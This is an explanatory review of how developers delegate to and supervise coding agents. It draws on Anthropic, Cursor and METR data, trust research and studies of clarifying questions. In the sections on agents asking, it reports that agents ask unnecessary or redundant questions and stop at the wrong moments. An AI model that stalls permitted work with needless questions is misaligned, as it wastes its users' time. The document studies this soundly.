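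The chat data suggest that experienced users get better results. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. They also brought different tasks, which could explain the gap, so Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a company. The gap fell to about 3 points, or about 4 once Anthropic also accounted for the model, the purpose and the user's country.

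Learning is one explanation, and people who get better results have good reason to delegate more. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see the people who signed up a year ago and then left, who may have had worse results from the start. Its comparison also can't account for every difference among the people who stayed. Two users may both ask Claude to value a company, but the one who knows more about finance will probably ask better questions, regardless of how long either has used Claude.

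### Years in the profession

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of Cursor users. Schulz summarizes the results in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, written for Cursor, which sells the agent. Developers with more years of work experience accepted the agent's edits more often. Each additional standard deviation of experience went with an acceptance rate about 6% higher relative to the average.

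According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, more experienced developers accepted slightly more of the agent's edits, even when Sarkar accounted for role, sector and job level. If the average developer accepted 50% of the edits, one with 6.6 more years of experience (one standard deviation) would accept about 53%.

Cursor's autocomplete showed the reverse pattern, with junior developers accepting more suggestions. Schulz suggests that senior developers may give agents better instructions, feel more confident judging the code, or choose better-defined tasks. Using autocomplete requires less of these skills.

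A higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that senior developers delegate more, because they accept or reject an edit after the agent has made it, and the rate depends on the edit's quality as well as their willingness to trust it. A senior developer who accepts nine of ten small edits has a higher rate than a junior who accepts six of ten large ones, but may have delegated much less work. The results also compare developers by seniority, not by how long they have used Cursor, and someone with twenty years in the profession may be new to it.

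In a sample of 1,000 users, about 61% of conversations opened with a request to write code, and most of the others opened with a request for an explanation or a plan. More experienced developers were more likely to plan before generating code. LeadDev reports that they were also more likely to ask the agent to interpret code. They may be keeping more control over the approach or delegating part of the planning as well, depending on how much of the agent's plan they change.

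Sarkar also measured what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code. He compared 24 organizations that already used Cursor with 8 that didn't. Merged pull requests rose by 39% in the first group relative to the trend in the second. The number of lines and files in each pull request didn't change significantly. Neither did the share of changes that developers later undid, although that measure misses errors that nobody noticed. These are effects of access to an agent and a new default, so they don't show what happens as people gain experience with it.

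Sarkar's later study with Cursor, which Melas-Kyriazi summarizes for the company in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, is more relevant to learning. It covered 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026 and found that average weekly messages per user rose by 44%. When better models came out, developers first used them for more work of the same complexity, and began giving them more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, highly complex messages increased by 68% and simple ones by 22%.

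The delay suggests that a better model alone doesn't immediately change what people delegate. Sarkar and Cursor propose that developers needed time to discover what the new models could do, and that companies needed time to reorganize their work. But the data are totals for each date, so some of the growth may have come from new users who brought harder tasks. Most of the increase in complex messages also came in the last six weeks of the study, so it is unclear whether it continued.

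## Why does delegation grow?

Delegation probably grows mostly because models improve and users get better at working with them, which both reduce the human time a delegated task needs. Product defaults, employer pressure and habit can also increase delegation, even when it saves no time. These causes overlapped in time, so usage records can't cleanly separate them.

### When delegation pays

A simple rule helps to compare the explanations. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Delegating a task saves time when

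*I* + *C* + *pR* < *H*.

Here *I* is the time it takes to instruct the agent, *C* the time to check its work, *p* the chance that it fails, *R* the time to repair a failure, and *H* the time to do the whole task by hand. *I*, *C*, *R* and *H* are measured in hours of human time. The agent's running time doesn't count if the developer has something else to do meanwhile.

Say the hotel wants a page where guests can change their arrival date, which its developer could write in three hours. Instructing the agent takes 15 minutes and checking its work takes 45. The agent fails three times in ten, and after a failure the developer has to write the page by hand. On average, delegating costs

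0.25 + 0.75 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 hours,

which is about an hour less than doing it by hand.

Experience can reduce the time a developer spends on instructions, checking and repairs. A developer who keeps the team's conventions in a standing instruction file might need five minutes to write instructions for a task. Knowing where the agent usually goes wrong might cut the checking to half an hour. Choosing suitable tasks might reduce failures to two in ten, and stopping the agent early might reduce each repair to two hours. Delegating a task would then take just under an hour of the developer's time on average.

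Smaller tasks also become worth delegating as users gain experience. If instructing and checking take the same time whatever the task's size, and repair time grows in proportion to the task, the beginner saves time only on tasks that take more than about 86 minutes by hand, while the experienced developer saves time on anything over about 40 minutes. But a better model would also fail less often and need less explanation, so we can't tell from a rise in delegation alone whether the user or the model improved.

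Skipping the check saves another 45 minutes at first, but errors can take longer to fix later. If the page saves the wrong dates and nobody notices for a week, someone has to find the fault, correct the bookings and call the guests. If that takes nine hours, delegating without a check takes 0.25 + 0.3 × 9 = 2.95 hours on average, almost as long as writing the page by hand. The developer spends only 15 minutes at first, and seven times in ten nothing goes wrong. When something does, a colleague may do the repair, so the developer may never learn how long it took.

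### Earned trust and complacency

Research on automation offers two accounts of why people check less over time. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. People misuse a system they trust too much and leave it idle if they trust it too little. Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely people's trust varies with a system's capability. A developer whose trust has good resolution might let an agent write tests unsupervised but watch it closely when it changes the payment code.

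Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviews experiments in which people missed failures in the automated systems they were monitoring, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't prevent it.

If developers' trust is calibrated, they will delegate more as an agent becomes more reliable, starting with the tasks it handles well, and pull back after failures. Developers will check less after a run of successes if they become complacent, even where the risk remains high, and especially when they run several agents at once.

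A decline in checking fits both explanations, because checking less can be the right decision. In the example, a check takes 0.75 hours and shortens the repair from nine hours to three, assuming it catches every failure, so it is worth doing only if the agent fails more than 0.75 / 6 = 12.5% of the time. Usage records would look the same for a developer who stops checking when failures drop from 30% to 10%, which is good calibration, and for one who stops while failures are still at 30%, which is complacency.

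The rise in auto-approve with tenure therefore can't settle why delegation grows. Anthropic's interviews with its engineers support calibration, since many chose to delegate tasks that were low-stakes or easy to check. Calibration is a weaker explanation for the lower human involvement in complex tasks on Anthropic's developer platform, because agents presumably fail more often on those tasks. The number of steps in those tasks may explain it better.

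Some users may also give an agent more freedom without trusting it more. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* points out that full autonomy is less risky in a container, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can affect. A developer who moves an agent into a container may therefore turn off its approval prompts while still expecting it to fail just as often.

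### Do users lag behind what models can do?

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest Claude Code turns grew smoothly from October 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic reasons that if capability alone had set the length of turns, it would have jumped with each new model. The company suggests instead that heavy users came to trust the tool, tried more ambitious tasks and benefited from product improvements. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also say that models can already do more than people ask of them. All three companies gain if customers delegate more.

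Better models could still be the main cause of a smooth rise in turn length. In the Cursor study of 500 companies, developers took weeks to adjust to new models. If they adjust at different times, a sudden improvement in the model produces a gradual rise, and Anthropic's seven-day average smooths any jump further. The delay does support a weaker version of the overhang, in which users take a few weeks to catch up with each new model.

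Jellyfish's telemetry shows a less even pattern. The length of the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, spiked soon after Claude Opus 4.7 appeared and then fell back. jellyfishresearch thinks users explore a new model and gain trust in it until they reach a stable level. The spike could also have come from enthusiasts, who tend to switch first and may save their longest jobs for the new model. Because the model had few users at first, a handful of long jobs could have raised the 99.9th percentile sharply.

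Agents also limit their own turns. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 12% of the time to request missing credentials or access, which even a user who trusted it completely would have to supply.

### What time horizons measure

Anthropic also bases its claim of an overhang on METR's time horizons, which have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to measure such a capable model precisely.

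It has since added harder ones. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

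1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, whatever the value of *k*.

If *k* is 1, a value chosen here for simplicity, the curve gives these results for the hotel's three-hour page, with the original times for instructing and checking:

| Time horizon | Chance of failure | Average human time if delegated |
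|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 37.5% | 2.1 hours |
| 12 hours | 20% | 1.6 hours |
| 27 hours | 10% | 1.3 hours |

Better models could therefore make delegation much more attractive even if the user doesn't change. At a 27-hour horizon, the failure rate even falls below 12.5%, the threshold below which checking is no longer worthwhile. But that threshold assumes a nine-hour repair. If an unnoticed error took up 60 hours, checking would be worthwhile at any failure rate above about 1.3%.

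A time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly says it does not show how long an agent can act autonomously. jellyfishresearch seems to confuse the two when it uses METR's trend to predict that agents will be able to run for up to four hours by the end of 2026.

METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If an agent works six times as fast, a task that takes a person five hours takes the agent 50 minutes. That is close to the 42 minutes Anthropic gives for the longest turns, so those turns may already have included tasks near the model's limit. Anthropic concedes that the two measures aren't directly comparable, but still concludes that together they suggest an overhang.

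Growth rates are also hard to compare. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that took 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about two to eleven and a half hours.

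METR's tasks also differ from everyday work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The people who attempt METR's tasks also start with little background, like a new hire. A developer who knows the code might finish a "five-hour" task in two hours, which leaves less time for an agent to save.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this difference is enormous. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam compared the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time with estimates based on benchmark scores. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A separate comparison with the strongest models of September 2026 implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. If so, a developer who gives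 an agent small jobs and watches it closely may be judging its abilities correctly.

An agent can be worth using even when its reliability is well below 80%. With the original time estimates, the hotel's developer saves time on the three-hour page if the agent succeeds more than one time in three. OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. At that rate, delegating the page would take 2.6 hours of human time on average, saving about 23 minutes. The OpenAI data include only tasks that people chose to delegate, so they don't measure how many suitable tasks people kept for themselves.

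Users can raise an agent's success rate by learning which tasks suit it. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a developer learned to avoid the tasks it always fails, and the agent succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, its success rate would rise from 50% to 75% with no change in the model.

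### Can developers judge the benefit?

Learning of this kind requires developers to notice when an agent saves them time, but METR's first trial suggests they can badly misjudge this. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They believed AI had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. They accepted fewer than 44% of code suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI-written code. Perhaps the work felt faster because it took less effort, even though checking and correcting used up the time saved.

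Those tools are long out of date, and METR started a second trial in August 2025. It recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks from their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. METR (2026) reported in February that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more), so a small slowdown remains possible for both groups.

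METR considers the estimates unreliable because many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide a large benefit. For example, a developer might have nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, but the trial would show no benefit if the developer withheld the large task. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. It had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers couldn't say how long a task had taken because they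 had worked on something else while the agent ran.

The main problem with METR's attempt to repeat its study was that the developers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates this by saying that METR couldn't repeat the study because developers refused to participate. Developers' reluctance to participate shows that they expected to gain from AI, but so did the developers in the first trial, who lost time.

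In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gives reasons to doubt such a large effect. METR also distinguishes between the speed-up on the tasks people used to do, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work.

The speed-up on a task can differ widely from the benefit of delegating it. If an agent lets a hotel's developer build a dashboard in 2 hours instead of 20, the task goes ten times faster. But if the dashboard is worth only as much to the hotel as 3 hours of the developer's ordinary work, the developer has gained the equivalent of one hour. Someone who thinks mainly about the 18 hours saved will overestimate the benefit and may delegate too much of this kind of work.

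The most recent trial doesn't rely on self-reports, and reluctance to work without AI isn't a problem because every participant had an AI model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, all participants had to speed up the same program for training an AI model. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is good evidence that a better model reduces the human time needed for a given job, although the trial covers only one job and doesn't compare either model with working by hand.

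### Defaults, workplace pressure and habit

Product defaults can increase or decrease delegation. Claude Code's old default of manual approval kept auto-approve use down, while under the newer default of auto mode, users may delegate approvals without deciding to. Defaults probably also affect how much work people hand over, since merged pull requests rose after Cursor made its agent the default.

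Employers can also push delegation up. According to The Next Web, Amazon dropped a leaderboard that tracked employees' use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and Uber spent its AI budget in four months. Such a leaderboard rewards people for delegating even when they could do the task faster by hand. Two examples from large companies don't show how much of the overall growth comes from employer pressure. That pressure is unlikely to explain the peak in turn length around the 2025 holidays, if Anthropic is right that people were working on hobby projects then.

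Habit is harder to test as an explanation. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. They may have been in the habit of using an agent, or known that it saved them hours, or both. Researchers could test for habit by giving regular users a less capable agent. People who delegate out of habit would keep giving it the same tasks, while people who respond to its performance would take some of them back.

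Delegation can also reinforce itself if developers lose the skills they no longer practice, as some of Anthropic's engineers feared. Under the original assumptions, a task that takes 80 minutes by hand isn't worth delegating. If the developer gets out of practice and the task takes 100 minutes, delegating it saves time even though the agent hasn't improved.

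## How do developers supervise a delegated task, and what must they know?

Experienced developers concentrate on planning a task and reviewing the result, and often leave the agent alone in between. They need to know the subject well enough to say what they want and to notice when the agent has produced something else. A background in programming seems to matter less, although the largest study on this used an AI model to judge both the users' expertise and their success.

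### Seven stages of supervision

Engineers studied how people supervise machines long before coding agents existed. Thomas Sheridan's framework of human supervisory control, which covers systems such as autopilots and industrial robots, has five stages. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result before planning again.

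Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, adapted this framework to coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes each on tasks from their own projects, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervise an agent. Their version of the framework has seven stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | Closest match in Sheridan's framework |
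|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria in words the agent can act on | Plan, and the first round of Teach |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits as they appear | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | No direct match |
| Review | Checks the finished work against what they wanted | Part of Monitor |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teach, after an intervention |
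| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Part of Intervene |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that the agent can use next time | Learn |

Sheridan separates planning from teaching because the machines he had in mind needed commands. A coding agent can work from a plan in ordinary language, so writing the plan is also the first round of teaching. Teaching becomes a separate stage only when the developer needs to correct something.

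Developers need a separate review stage because a plan never covers everything. One participant said that the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and that these guesses only become visible in the finished work. In Sheridan's framework the supervisor learns, but these developers also wrote down what they learned for the agent, for example in a standing instruction file.

Developers may go through the stages more than once. They revise a plan until they are satisfied, often using an AI model as a critic. While the agent runs, they switch between monitoring and waiting. During this time, one participant planned a different task and another sometimes watched YouTube. If developers notice a fundamental problem, they stop the agent and return to the plan. After a review, they either teach the agent, which starts another run and another review, or fix the code by hand and review it again.

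Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the stages they chose. The study also describes what developers do but doesn't test whether it works, so it can't show, for example, whether an extra half hour of planning saves more than half an hour of correction.

### One task through the loops

A developer with ten years' experience illustrates these loops well. Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed him and 12 others for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). Their study predates the seven stages, but his task fits them well.

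A developer was using Cursor to improve a prototype for AI safety work. He wanted users to be able to score an annotation from 1 to 4 by hovering over it and pressing a number key. In his prompt, he described this behavior, asked for the scores to be saved with the other data, and told the agent to ignore one panel of the screen for now. He then listed three steps (add a score field to the data, add the keyboard shortcuts, and display the scores) and told the agent to do only the first.

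This prompt was both the plan and the first instruction. The first step was so small that the developer would not have waited long for the agent to finish. He reviewed its work by reading the changed lines and trying out the program. A new data field has no visible effect until the program displays it, so at this point he could have found a mistake only by reading the changed lines.

This developer told the agent to make any corrections, so he alternated between reviewing its work and teaching it. Other developers make small corrections themselves. One of Park's participants, who was fixing a trading system, changed some code by hand because it was faster than writing another prompt.

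Doing the steps one at a time took at least three rounds of work and review. A single prompt for all three could have taken only one round, but the agent might then have built the shortcuts and the display on a faulty data field before anyone reviewed the field.

The developer skipped the last stage, keeping no files to carry plans or context into later sessions. Other developers use it heavily. One on Reddit described a file in which the agent has to record every mistake it makes. After the date fix, the hotel's developer could use such a file to record that arrival dates are calendar dates and that the site should never convert them to the guest's time zone.

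### The whole task or one part at a time

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that smaller steps help. The study observed 19 Microsoft employees using Cursor on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in projects they had already contributed to. Some participants gave the agent the whole issue and asked for a solution. Others divided the issue into parts and moved on from each part only when they were satisfied with it. Participants who handed over the whole issue succeeded 38% of the time, while those who worked part by part succeeded 83% of the time.

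Working in parts took more effort, with an average of 11 prompts per issue compared with 7 when developers handed over the whole issue. But it solved 83% of issues instead of 38%, so it took fewer prompts per solved issue, about 13 instead of 18.

The failures help explain the difference. When an agent got a whole issue wrong, the developer had to understand a large change, work out the reasoning behind it and find the faulty part. A developer who checks each part has less to search through.

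The exact percentages deserve little weight because the published counts are inconsistent. Kumar and colleagues report 18 issues on which participants gave the agent one part of the work at a time. An 83% success rate on those issues would mean 15 successes. The study had only 16 successes in total, which leaves one for participants who handed over the whole issue, too few for their reported 38% success rate. Some issues may count under both approaches, since at least one participant started by handing over the whole issue and gave more guidance when the agent struggled.

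Participants also chose their own approach. One said they delegated self-contained issues whole but gave more guidance on issues involving several parts of the code. If others did the same, the issues handled in parts were harder, and the advantage of working in parts is larger than it looks. But people who can divide an issue sensibly may already understand it better, which would make the advantage look larger than it is. Participants who worked in parts read existing code on 83% of their issues, compared with 60% for the others.

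Knowledge of the project seems to have helped in its own right. Participants succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they told the agent something it couldn't have learned from the issue or its surroundings, such as a team convention, but on only two of the seven where they didn't.

They also succeeded on 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some code themselves, and on 5 of the 15 where they wrote none. This difference is harder to interpret, because people may finish code by hand only when the agent has nearly solved the problem. Testing or debugging by hand made no clear difference.

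The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and only 3 of the 19 participants had used Cursor before. Newer models can handle much larger tasks, so a task that needed four parts then may no longer need dividing. Dividing the work can still help, though. In mid-2026, one developer on Reddit reported splitting features into smaller pieces than they would have when coding by hand, because the agent produced better work that way.

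Beginners can also gain from an agent on tasks it can't complete alone. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) gave 20 students who had never used a coding agent tasks that existing agents had failed to solve without help. With an agent, the students' solutions were on average 35% more correct than with GitHub Copilot, which they used regularly, and they spent about half as much time. The agent succeeded more often with a student involved than alone, which suggests that even inexperienced supervisors can contribute something.

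### Do professionals still keep control?

Huang and colleagues concluded that experienced developers control their agents instead of trusting them to work on their own. Between August and October 2025, they observed the 13 developers and surveyed 99 others. Two participants had plans with more than 70 steps but never let the agent do more than 6 at once. The median participant assigned fewer than two steps per prompt.

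How closely developers checked the agent's work depended on what they knew. Nine developers, all working in areas they knew, carefully reviewed every change. Three working outside their specialty let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read its code. They watched its decisions and tested the program, and two of them refused to let it install extra software packages.

The survey respondents gave agents simple work and kept complex work for themselves. In their written answers, 33 described agents as suitable for small or simple tasks and one as unsuitable. For following a well-defined plan, the count was 28 to 2. More respondents described agents as unsuitable than suitable for complex tasks (16 to 3), work with existing or legacy code (17 to 3), and business logic or other tasks that need domain knowledge (15 to 2). Twelve said agents were unsuitable for replacing human expertise or decisions,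 and nobody disagreed.

Each count includes only people who raised the subject, so most respondents expressed no view on complex tasks. But Huang and colleagues recruited them through AI projects on GitHub, where enthusiasts are common, so their reluctance means more than it would from a random group of developers.

Later evidence supports part of this account. Park and colleagues found that developers in 2026 still set the goals and checked the results, both among their 19 participants and in 102 Reddit discussions from May to August. In the Reddit discussions, developers described writing down which files an agent may touch and what it must leave alone. In Anthropic's data from October 2025 to April 2026, users still made most of the planning decisions.

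Developers are probably less likely to watch every step than they once were. In Kumar's study, participants followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts, while some developers in the Reddit discussions reported letting agents run for days. Of the 1,114 comments about supervision that Park and colleagues collected from a sample of 30 discussions, 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. People may find review more interesting to discuss, and Kumar's participants knew that researchers were watching them. But waiting was common enough among Park's participants to count as a separate stage.

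Developers have also begun to delegate supervision. Some have one agent review another's code, preferably with a model from a different company, so that the two are less likely to miss the same errors. Others use small scripts that run a test after every edit and immediately report failures to the agent. The developer then reviews work that has passed several checks. This saves effort, but the developer may never see how often the agent fails.

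The most outdated finding is that professionals withhold complex work from agents. In the Cursor study of 500 companies, the number of highly complex messages grew much faster than the number of simple ones up to March 2026. Park's participants included someone moving a blog to a new database and someone building a website to analyze bid documents. Even in 2025, the developer with the annotation task had used agents to move a program to React, a widely used library for building interfaces. The move took three days instead of an estimated two weeks, and he didn't think his team had found any bugs since.

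Some developers still write the hardest parts themselves. One on Reddit implements difficult architectural decisions by hand to stay aware of what the agent is building. Huang and colleagues expected agents to become suitable for more tasks, and human supervision to remain necessary for production software.

Their broader claim about control is hard to disprove because they count many things as control, from reading every line of code to reading none but trying out the result. A developer could stop reading the code and only try out the result, handing over far more work and checking far less, and still count as being in control.

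### Who decides, and what expertise adds

Anthropic's June 2026 study measured this division of labor in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. It used a model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, to attribute each planning or execution decision to the user or to Claude.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, but these figures don't reflect how much each decision mattered. If the user chooses a page's title, colors and layout and Claude chooses the database, the user has made three of the four decisions, but Claude has made the one that is hardest to change later.

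The model also rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python could count as an expert if they specified the exact rules a script must follow to reconcile accounts and spotted a case it got wrong.

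Experts' prompts led to more than twice as many actions as novices' prompts and about five times as much output (3,200 words compared with 600). Much of this gap reflects differences in the work. When Anthropic accounted for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 41% and 63% in total. This adjustment may understate the effect of expertise, because experts may get more from an agent partly by choosing more valuable tasks.

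Sessions also succeeded more often when the user had more expertise. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. It compared sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month, with users in similar occupations.

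| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% from intermediate up |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% from intermediate up |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% from intermediate up |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% for everyone else |

"Trouble" here means verified evidence that something had gone wrong, such as a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. An "abandoned" session is one that failed without producing any code. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough to supervise an agent nearly as well as an expert.

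Working in software made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates of at least partial success were almost identical, at 89% and 88%. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software professionals. They may be good at giving instructions, or they may tell Claude more often that it has done what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

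### Expertise and success in the same transcript

The same problem affects the main result, because the model rates expertise and success from the same text. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also provide the evidence needed for a verified success. A user who got an equally good fix but closed the window without commenting would look less expert and less successful.

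A difference in how often successes leave firm evidence could produce the whole gap in verified success, even if expertise had no effect on actual success. Suppose novices and experts both succeed in 80% of sessions, but 40% of the experts' successes leave firm evidence and only 19% of the novices' do. Verified success would then be 32% for experts and about 15% for novices, close to the published figures.

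This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require firm evidence. But the ratings of success and expertise come from the same transcripts, so a smooth session could still make the user look more expert. A session in which Claude keeps correcting the user could lower both ratings, whatever the user knows.

Kumar's study offers some independent support. Researchers coded what participants told the agent, and participants reported whether they were satisfied with the result. Those who contributed expert knowledge did better, although the sample was tiny.

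A stronger test would rate expertise from the user's first message alone, so that the session's outcome couldn't influence the model's rating. It would also measure success outside the transcript, for example by checking whether the code was still in use a month later. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens to the code after a session. This matters most for people without a programming background, who may be able to confirm that a page works but not to recognize a security flaw in it.

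### When the agent asks

An agent can ask questions to fill in some of what its supervisor leaves out. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Of all the times Claude stopped itself, 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval for an action.

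Frequent questions from Claude don't necessarily mean that a task is well supervised. Anthropic concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moment, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much it matters when an agent receives missing information. The researchers removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a set point in the agent's work, so the results didn't depend on whether the agent asked for it. The experiment covered 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of general tool-use tasks, where timing mattered most.

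| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A missing goal means that the agent doesn't know what it should produce, while a missing input means that it doesn't know which data to use. Gulati and colleagues explain the effect of timing with a simple limit:

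*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

*V*(*t*) is the value of an answer at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. At the start, knowing the goal raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. If three-quarters of the agent's actions depended on a wrong guess about the goal, a correct answer could add at most a quarter of that, or 10 points, which happens to match the gain in the table at 30% of the way through.

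Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task. Their figures support this only weakly, since providing the information at that point raised the success rate from 33% to 36%. Providing it at the 90% mark seemed to do harm, perhaps because the agent tried to rework a nearly finished job and ran out of room. Each result rests on at most 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

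Late answers may be more useful in programming. On code repair tasks that left out a constraint the fix had to follow, agents succeeded 56% of the time if they never learned the constraint, 68% if they learned it 90% of the way through, and 81% if they knew it from the start. The formula assumes that an agent can't undo its earlier actions, but an agent can usually rewrite code. These success rates are tentative because only 18 of the 84 tasks involved code repair.

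Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask questions during simulated office tasks that all lacked some information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues say GPT-5.2 asked too much, which seems harsh given that every task had gaps, although some were harmless. Its timing was the clearer problem, because most of the benefit of knowing the goal was gone by the 43% mark. All three models date from late 2025, so current agents may behave differently.

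Agents also ask questions they don't need to ask. *LHAW* (2026), a set of deliberately incomplete tasks, counts a question as unnecessary if the task already contains the answer, and as redundant if the agent has already asked it. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents ask such questions and often fail to ask necessary ones when the model decides for itself whether to ask.

*CONTRA* proposes a test for whether an agent should ask a question. The agent writes versions of the program based on different possible answers, and asks only if the versions behave differently. For the hotel's page for changing arrival dates, the agent should ask whether a guest can move a booking to a more expensive date, because the answer changes what the page does. It needn't ask what to name the file. This method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did with the same underlying model.

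Even a necessary question is useless if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined the questions agents might ask before starting incomplete software tasks, and found that extra questions can waste the user's time without improving the result. Irrelevant answers can also cancel out the benefit of useful ones, because the agent has to work with both.

How an agent phrases a question affects what its supervisor needs to know. A hotel manager may not know whether the booking site should store arrival dates as timestamps or calendar dates. But the manager can easily say whether guests in New York and Tokyo should see the same arrival date for the same booking, and the agent can use that answer to choose the format.

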